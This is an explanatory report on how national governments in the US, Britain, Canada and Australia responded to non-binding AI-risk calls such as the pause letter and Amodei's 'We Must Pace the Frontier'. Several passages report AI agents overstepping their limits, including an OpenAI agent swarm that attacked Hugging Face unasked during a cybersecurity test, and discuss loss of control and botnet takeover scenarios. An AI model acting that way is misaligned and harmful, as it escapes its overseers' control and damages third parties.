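# How national governments respond to non-binding calls on AI risk from researchers and industry

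## Non-binding calls on AI risk and the ways a government can respond

A non-binding call is a public request or warning that places no legal duty on those who make it or those it addresses. Since March 2023, researchers, company executives and public figures have directed a series of such calls at governments and at the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Governments' responses have ranged from silence to legislation, though a call did not necessarily cause the response that followed it.

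The calls take several forms. An open letter is usually addressed to someone but published for everyone to read. A one-sentence statement leaves out nearly all the argument, so people who disagree about the reasons can still sign it. A petition seeks as many signatures as possible. Some parliaments run official petition systems in which a petition with enough signatures gets a reply, but the AI petitions have mostly been on private websites, where no such rule applies. An essay has one author and relies on that author's standing. In a voluntary pledge, a company promises to follow stated safety practices itself, with no legal penalty written into the promise.

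Open letters and pledges on AI risk are not legally binding because they do not go through a process that creates legal obligations, such as passing a statute, ratifying a treaty or agreeing a contract. An open letter does not bind even the people who sign it. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he announced xAI, a new company that would train them. Pledges carry slightly more legal weight because a company that misleads customers about its safety practices may break consumer-protection law, though the offence would be the deception, not the broken promise.

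### The main calls

Six calls recur in the debate. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In September 2025 three research and policy organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly, and a month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The two main calls of 2026 came from inside the industry. Employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, and in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay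 proposing a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities.

The table gives the number of signatories at or near launch. The figures for the two 2023 calls come from Fortune (2023) and Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The figure for the superintelligence statement comes from CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*.

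| Call | Date | Who signed | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Dated 22 March 2023, in the news by 29 March | More than 1,100 people, among them AI researchers, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | All AI labs, then governments | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4"; failing that, governments should "institute a moratorium" |
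| Extinction statement, Center for AI Safety | 30 May 2023 | More than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers | None named | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", to rank "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 22 September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state, and 70 organisations | Governments | An international agreement on prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026 |
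| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | 22 October 2025 | More than 700 scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, then the general public | None named | A ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in" |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies | The US government | Support for an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" |
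| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei | September 2026 | One chief executive | AI companies, the US and other democratic governments | Outside evaluators inside every frontier company, shared limits on the pace of progress, then global coordination |

These requests differ in kind. The extinction statement only names a priority. The Center for AI Safety said it was meant to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A government or a company can agree with the statement without spending anything or stopping anyone's work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not.

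The pause letter is far more specific. It sets a threshold (GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model that month) and a minimum length, and requires the pause to be public, verifiable and shared by all key actors. The labs were to spend the time writing common safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research. Two days after the letter made the news, the organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The request was exact enough for anyone to check whether companies had met it, and CyberScoop noted that the leading companies did not pause. Amodei,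 whose company was one of them, still thinks that pausing "made little sense back then", since the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

The Statement on Superintelligence changed the request to a prohibition with no end date and two conditions for lifting it, scientific consensus and public buy-in. The text doesn't specify who would certify the consensus, or what share of which public would amount to buy-in. In a US poll the institute published alongside it, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is some evidence about buy-in, though it comes from the campaign itself. The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's own page, it means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, *Prominent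 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" such tasks. A legislator drafting a ban would have to choose, and the second version would cover systems much sooner. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied in the press release that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

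*Pacing the Frontier* is a fourth kind of call. Its signatories asked for the means to slow development later, not for a stop or pause now (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies must slow down already, while continuing to train models. His requests have become stricter over the year. He had earlier backed little more than transparency rules, but in June he wanted mandatory outside testing and an agency able to block dangerous models (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). By the end of November, he was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

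Organisers word their calls to attract signatures. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves out the word "extinction", which its organisers considered using, because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. It refers instead to losing "meaningful human control", which the organisers regard as the precursor to most of the worst outcomes. This is probably a sensible choice for a campaign, but a long list of names on a broad sentence is only weak evidence that the signatories agree on what to do, even though it is good evidence that they are concerned.

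Signature counts need similar care. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and the Future of Life Institute verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review signatures. The red lines organisers invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". By contrast, anyone can sign the Statement on Superintelligence, and its total passed 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute's pages now give two totals, 71,390 and 134,015, and the smaller includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition. A government that wants to know what AI specialists think learns more from the first few hundred names than from the later ones.

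The calls do not all ask governments for the same thing. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a group of companies published a letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, and interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on such models. Officials in Washington received both requests in the same week.

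### What the signatories are worried about

The calls are short, and most leave the risks largely unexplained. The fullest international account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Systemic risks, such as job losses and weakened human judgement, come from wide use by people with no bad intent.

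The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others. Harm from AI-generated scams is well documented, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The main one is loss of control, which is also the risk behind the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. The most dramatic requests therefore have the weakest evidence, which explains much of the reluctance they meet.

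That evidence has since grown. Bengio and colleagues, using material published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that AI now speeds up the development of its successors.

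Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may happen first. People who sign calls on AI risk tend to worry more about waiting too long, and much of the disagreement with them is about which mistake would be harder to undo.

### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law falls between a call and a law. It consists of written standards, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that states or companies accept without being legally bound. Unlike a call, which asks somebody else to act, soft law comes from the party whose conduct is in question. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, accepted that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. A state that ignored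 the declaration would face embarrassment and perhaps some diplomatic damage, but no legal action.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation, executive order or ratified treaty whose breach has legal consequences. Codification turns a voluntary promise into a binding rule. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most did so by choice. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish such a document and lets the state seek fines if they do not.

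A bill is not binding until it becomes law, however strict its wording. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it.

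Legislators sometimes make non-binding calls themselves. In September 2026, state lawmakers behind frontier AI safety laws asked AI companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could verify. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that their request was not a substitute for government action.

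### A scale for comparing responses

Governments rarely accept or reject a call outright. Most of their responses take one of seven forms, each with at least one real example.

1. No answer. The signatories of the pause letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. No government imposed one, and none owed the signatories an explanation.
2. Rejection. Two days after the red lines launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. He was speaking about such efforts in general, so this was a rejection of the idea more than a reply to the campaign.
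3. Acknowledgement. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared the extinction statement on social media and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. One legislator's support does not reach this step. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) commits a single member of Congress and not the US government.
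4. Convening. Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments also commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report*.
5. Brokered pledge. At the Seoul summit of May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced safety promises from 16 AI companies.
6. New institution or testing. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models.
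7. Binding rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

The steps measure how far a government has committed itself, not how much it has improved safety. A well-staffed testing institute may do more good than a vague statute. Governments also don't always take the steps in order or stay at the one they reach. President Trump, for example, revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Some measures fit two steps. In late July 2026 the Trump administration was close to issuing a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Such a framework combines a pledge with government testing.

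Calls also differ in what a government would have to do to satisfy them. An acknowledgement arguably satisfies the extinction statement in full. Satisfying *Pacing the Frontier* would take at least a convening, and more likely an institution to do the technical work. A lasting prohibition on superintelligence requires binding rules in every country able to build it. It would be unfair to rate a government that only acknowledged the extinction statement as less responsive than one that held a meeting about prohibiting superintelligence.

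The response lag is the time between a call and a particular step by a government, and a single call can have several. Sunak acknowledged the extinction statement within days, while the Bletchley summit opened five months after it. The short lag is fairly good evidence that the statement prompted his response, because he was commenting on the statement itself. The longer lag is much weaker evidence that the statement led to the summit, since by November the pause letter, the rapid spread of ChatGPT and Britain's own ambitions in AI policy had also had time to influence the same officials.

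## How calls reach governments, and when a government has to reply

Governments have no obligation to answer most calls on AI risk. People who want a guaranteed reply have to use a parliamentary channel set up for that purpose, mainly a petition on the parliament's own website, a question from a member or a committee report. Letters to a president, evidence to a committee and private meetings carry no duty to reply, though some get quicker results.

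### Petitions and their thresholds

The British and Canadian governments both promise to reply to petitions that reach a set number of signatures, under rules in UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work* and the House of Commons of Canada's *Public Petitions*. The table lists those thresholds and the usual time limits for replies to committee reports.

| Route | What triggers it | What follows | Time limit |
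|---|---|---|---|
| British petition on the official site | 10,000 signatures | Government response | None in the site's rules |
| British petition on the official site | 100,000 signatures | Parliament considers a debate, and almost always holds one | None in the site's rules |
| Canadian paper petition | 25 signatures, and an MP to present it | Government response to that petition | 45 calendar days |
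| Canadian e-petition | Five initial supporters, an MP's authorisation, then 500 signatures within 30 to 120 days | Government response to that petition | 45 calendar days |
| British select committee report | Publication | Government response | Two months, by convention |
| Australian Senate committee report | Publication | Government response | Three months |
| Canadian House committee report | A request from the committee | Comprehensive government response | 120 days |

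British petitions that repeat the well-known calls have fallen far short of the signatures needed for a government reply. A 2023 petition for a global moratorium on AI closed with 145 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*. Woolley (2026), in *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, made a request close to that of the Statement on Superintelligence and had 56 signatures in June, three months after publication. Moderators at UK Government and Parliament rejected another petition, which asked for impartial experts to brief Parliament on existential risk. They said that neither the government nor Parliament was directly responsible for the matter, though Parliament can decide who briefs it.

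These counts probably reflect where campaigns send their supporters more than what the British public thinks. The British government only has to answer petitions started on its official site, so it doesn't have to reply to the Statement on Superintelligence, despite its many thousands of signatures.

Canada's thresholds are so low that finding an MP is harder than meeting them. The rules have required a response since 1986, but for years the government faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Since 2003, missing the deadline has sent the matter to a committee, which must consider the failure within five sitting days. According to the House's procedural manual, ministers have complied better as a result. The government can still decide what to write in its reply.

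### Questions and debates: the House of Lords in January 2026

A member of a legislature can raise a call without collecting any signatures. Cardozo read the whole extinction statement to a minister in the Canadian Senate the day after it appeared (*Ministerial Question Period*). In Britain, ministers answer members' questions by convention, in writing or in the chamber. On 3 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, answered a written question about superintelligence by saying that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" and describing the work of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

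Members of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, pressed the government on the matter four times in 26 days. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of the security service MI5 had warned of systems that might evade human oversight (official record in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Members made the request much more directly in two exchanges at the end of the month.

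Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that on 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a peer from the governing Labour Party, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that superintelligence was the "subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". She said the AI Security Institute would help spot emerging risks and existing regulators would act on its findings. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the government had not even published a consultation on the binding rules promised in Labour's manifesto. Lloyd answered, "We do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, like the one under the philosopher Mary Warnock that worked out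 principles for embryo research in the 1980s, before much of the science was possible. Lloyd praised the institute's research but did not say whether the government would consider a commission.

Three days later Hunt opened a short debate on the narrower question of what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Of the ten members who spoke before the minister, five supported a moratorium or a ban, and five thought one unworkable or undesirable. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, believed that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham worried that a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligent AI first.

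Lloyd could therefore have refused the request with the support of half the speakers, but she neither refused nor accepted it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She told the House that the institute had tested more than 30 models, that a £15 million programme was funding alignment research, that Britain coordinated a network of AI testing bodies from ten countries, and that a government unit was investing over £500 million in British AI companies. She said she was "unable to speculate" on new laws, and she did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence" in her speech. In the trade press article *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, Hersey (2026) interpreted her emphasis on becoming a global leader in AI as a way of dismissing the proposal.

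Ministers seldom announce policy in a short debate, so some of this vagueness is routine. But Lloyd could have answered a question about the government's plans by saying it had none, and she didn't. On the response scale, she acknowledged the risk and gave no answer to the request. The duty to reply covers only the acknowledgement, since a minister fulfils it by speaking on the subject. On 3 February a different minister, Lord Leong, was more specific about timing than Lloyd had been. In a further exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament, he told Baroness Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

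### A committee report: Australia's 17-month answer

A committee has more standing than a single questioner because it takes evidence and reports to the whole chamber. The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, and the committee made 13 recommendations in its final report that November. The first was for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. McGrath and Reynolds wrote in *Dissenting report*, on behalf of the committee's members from the conservative Coalition, that safeguards must not infringe on the opportunities AI offers.

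The government tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, about 17 months after the report, although the Senate's limit is three months. The reply (Australian Government, 2026) has seven themed parts, each headed by a list of the recommendations it covers. All 13 recommendations appear at least once, but none is marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the part covering the first recommendation, the government writes that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", which implies that no dedicated law is coming. The only recommendations the government says it accepts come from a different inquiry, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

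The delay also meant that the government could draw on its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, and much of the reply restates that plan. The plan's most relevant measure for frontier models is a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years, which will test such models and advise ministers but "will not be a regulator". The institute is a real institution, the sixth step on the scale. It is much harder to tell whether the committee's work led to it, because the government presents the institute as part of its own regulatory approach.

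Hunter Jay, a software engineer who had asked the inquiry for such an institute, welcomed it but was unhappy with nearly everything else. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he complains that the government ignored two dangers, loss of control and the misuse of highly capable models. He is right that the reply doesn't discuss loss of control, but he overstates his case on misuse. The reply mentions a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI, and work on the security of critical infrastructure. Making a submission to an inquiry doesn't entitle anyone to a reply, however. The government owes its reply to the Senate, and a senator who wants to know what happened to recommendation one has to ask again.

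### Letters and private meetings

Nobody has to answer a letter to a head of government. The US government has no general duty to reply to the public. The First Amendment protects the right to petition, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that it does not oblige officials to listen or respond. On 30 July 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 14 other signatories wrote to President Trump about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (ARI 2026). They asked him to open an investigation with independent auditors, tied the request to an executive order on AI that he had signed on 2 June, and copied the letter to five senior officials, including the commerce secretary. The White House was free not to reply, but linking the request to the order was sensible because it gave officials an existing policy on which to base an answer.

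In Canada, 160 academics, lawyers and civil society groups signed a letter criticising the government's consultation on its AI strategy for its short timetable and for a task force without human rights representatives. The letter got an official reaction only because an MP used his speaking time in a House of Commons committee on 5 February 2026 to raise it with Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. Asked how many of the signatories he had met, Solomon replied that he was "not aware of the names of these 160", according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026).

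Company heads can reach ministers much more directly. At a hearing on 14 April, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Solomon told senators that he had met Anthropic's senior leaders that morning, partly about its restricted Mythos model, but gave no details. The tragedy at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia had also raised questions about how OpenAI escalates threats it detects among its users. Solomon said he summoned the company to Ottawa within 48 hours and then demanded a meeting with Sam Altman, its chief executive. He asked for a direct line from OpenAI to the Canadian police and for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's safety protocols.

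By contrast, Luc Thériault, the MP who raised the letter, said his committee had asked Solomon ten times to appear before he came. This suggests that access depends on who can help the minister with an urgent problem, though the comparison is a little unfair because Solomon had spoken to another committee in the meantime and had called OpenAI in himself. Jay notes that Amodei was in Canberra raising cyber and biological risks with the Australian government on the day it tabled its reply to the Senate. Private meetings like these may well influence governments more than any petition, but the public can rarely check because the participants decide what to disclose.

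### Campaigns that recruit legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, recruits MPs and peers because they can use parliamentary procedure to put the matter in front of the government. They can ask a question, present a petition, invite a witness or introduce a bill. A campaign that only publishes signatures from people outside parliament can't raise the matter in these ways.

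The Canadian campaign is an early-stage example of this method. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, Canadian legislators ask their government to seek an international ban on building superintelligence, with "trust but verify" checks on compliance. ControlAI invites MPs and senators to email their support, and gives the public a tool for writing to their own MP. The statement's signatories include Liberal, Conservative and independent members, and Martin Champoux signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists nine MPs and seven senators.

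The same request went before Canada's House of Commons ethics committee on 1 December 2025. The witnesses were Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the research company Conjecture. Leahy also advises ControlAI, which Alfour helped to found. Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence publicly as a security threat that could cause human extinction, begin negotiating an international prohibition, and prevent its development on Canadian soil (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). Some members were sympathetic, but one asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Alfour answered that no country could control such a system, so a country loses nothing by not building one. His argument holds only if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, which many governments doubt.

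A committee has to listen to expert evidence, but the government does not have to act on it. The closest thing to an official answer came in February, when Solomon appeared before the same committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, a member asks whether he will work with other countries on a structure to stop Canada "being overtaken in the race for artificial superintelligence". The chair wanted almost a one-word answer. Solomon said that the government had invested $50 million in the AI safety institute, that it was working with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that safety was "top of mind" in the national strategy. He did not say yes or no, and he did not address Leahy's three requests. The question was also less specific than those requests, which made it easier to avoid. Witnesses have kept making such requests, and in April 2026 one told a Senate committee that Canada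 must ban superintelligence, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

The parliamentarians' statement has no standing in the procedure of either house, so no minister has to answer it, no matter who signs it. If any of the nine MPs presented the same request as a paper petition, which needs only 25 valid signatures, the government would have to respond in writing within 45 days. The reply might be as evasive as Solomon's, but it would at least be a response to the actual request.

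In Britain the campaign is further along. During the January debate, Hunt and another peer, Baroness Foster, thanked ControlAI for its support, and Clement-Jones said more than 100 parliamentarians backed its campaign. By July, Sobel, a Labour MP, put the coalition at over 125, which is less than a tenth of the two Houses. Sobel describes these members as backing binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which does not necessarily mean they want a ban. In the January debate, Clement-Jones also mistakenly attributed the two conditions for lifting a ban to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which he had joined. Those conditions come from the Statement on Superintelligence.

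On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. It would also create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek an international ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

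The bill drew a clearer answer than the debate had. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Britain had a new government by then, so the change may be partly due to different ministers. The bill was also harder to evade than a question about plans, because the government had to decide whether to back a specific text.

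## Why governments accept or reject a call

Whether a government accepts a call seems to depend mostly on how much it would have to give up and whether officials already wanted something similar. The strength of the evidence matters less than signatories hope. Between 2023 and 2026, the evidence of danger grew and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies joined the warnings, yet the US government's response became far more hostile. Because the presidency also changed hands, comparing the two years can't fully separate the effect of the request from the effect of who was president.

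### 2023: leaders repeat the warning but not the pause

Officials moved quickly in 2023. On 4 May, five weeks after the pause letter made the news, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced that Britain would host the summit later held at Bletchley Park.

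A dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published an open letter in April. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for a global summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement word for word in her State of the Union address that September and proposed an expert body on AI similar to the UN's climate panel.

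None of these leaders took up the pause. Von der Leyen could quote the extinction statement without having to act on it, but a moratorium would have meant stopping some of America's most valuable companies from training more powerful AI systems, which would probably have required new powers from Congress.

### 2026: the employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less than the pause letter had. It had 1,224 signatures the day after its release, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". The companies want a third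 party's support if they ever do slow down.

Amodei's essay of 12 September turned this into a three-step plan. The first step, "embedded evaluators", would give independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of ongoing access to a company as its employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

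Under "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In an example from *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for companies considering such a deal, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass set alignment checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also limit computing power, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thinks regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective way to do this. Because laws take time, he wants companies to start working together voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

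The last step is "global coordination", in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify them. Amodei does not insist on a strict order. He believes an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

American competition law is an obstacle to the middle step. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. Holland & Knight warn that a court could put a joint slowdown in that category, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research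 together and each set its own development schedule, but that would do little to coordinate their pace.

Amodei therefore suggested, in a footnote, "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already raised the antitrust problem in June, after Anthropic first suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

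Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day, but Trump rejected it within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On Monday 14 September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

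### Losing to China

Trump's main argument was that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the United States is ahead and should stay there. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium for the same reason, saying that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted the companies to lead on safety instead.

Johnson's objection was partly to a moratorium, which neither of the 2026 calls asked for. Amodei wants training to continue at a slower rate. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and better protect American models from theft, so that the United States can slow down without giving up its lead.

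Whether that works depends on how long the lead is compared with the time safety research needs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, the China objection is a good argument against a slowdown by the United States alone, but also an argument for international tools to slow everyone, which is what the employees asked for. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal.

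A negotiated slowdown in AI development would need the Chinese government's support. Its foreign ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's technological development and called for cooperation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. The state-backed *Global Times* said Amodei had a "Cold War" mentality. The chip controls that would make an American slowdown feasible may therefore make a Chinese one harder to negotiate, a tension Amodei has not fully resolved. Still, China did not refuse to discuss safety. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

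### Regulatory capture and the antitrust waiver

Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the charge to almost every part of Amodei's essay. It argues that established companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a newcomer, and that models anyone can download may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. It also questions the independence of evaluators such as METR, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

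The proposed antitrust waiver attracted the most suspicion. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies doubted that it would stay harmless, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. PYMNTS describes the request as a narrow waiver for safety work, while Law360 describes it as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies could use the broad version to agree on when to release products.

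Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, but he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design that regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

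The best reply to the capture objection is that the rules Amodei wants would apply to frontier developers, including his own company, and not to every start-up. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to do. These points are a fairly good answer to the claim that regulation as such is a trick, but a weaker one on the waiver and on evaluators whom the companies choose and pay. The objection doesn't justify refusing to regulate, because a government that took it seriously could choose the evaluators itself and send an official to the companies' meetings.

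### Exaggerated risk

Trump also said that the warnings were overblown, and he had some grounds for this. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast about capabilities that no one had yet observed in a misaligned system.

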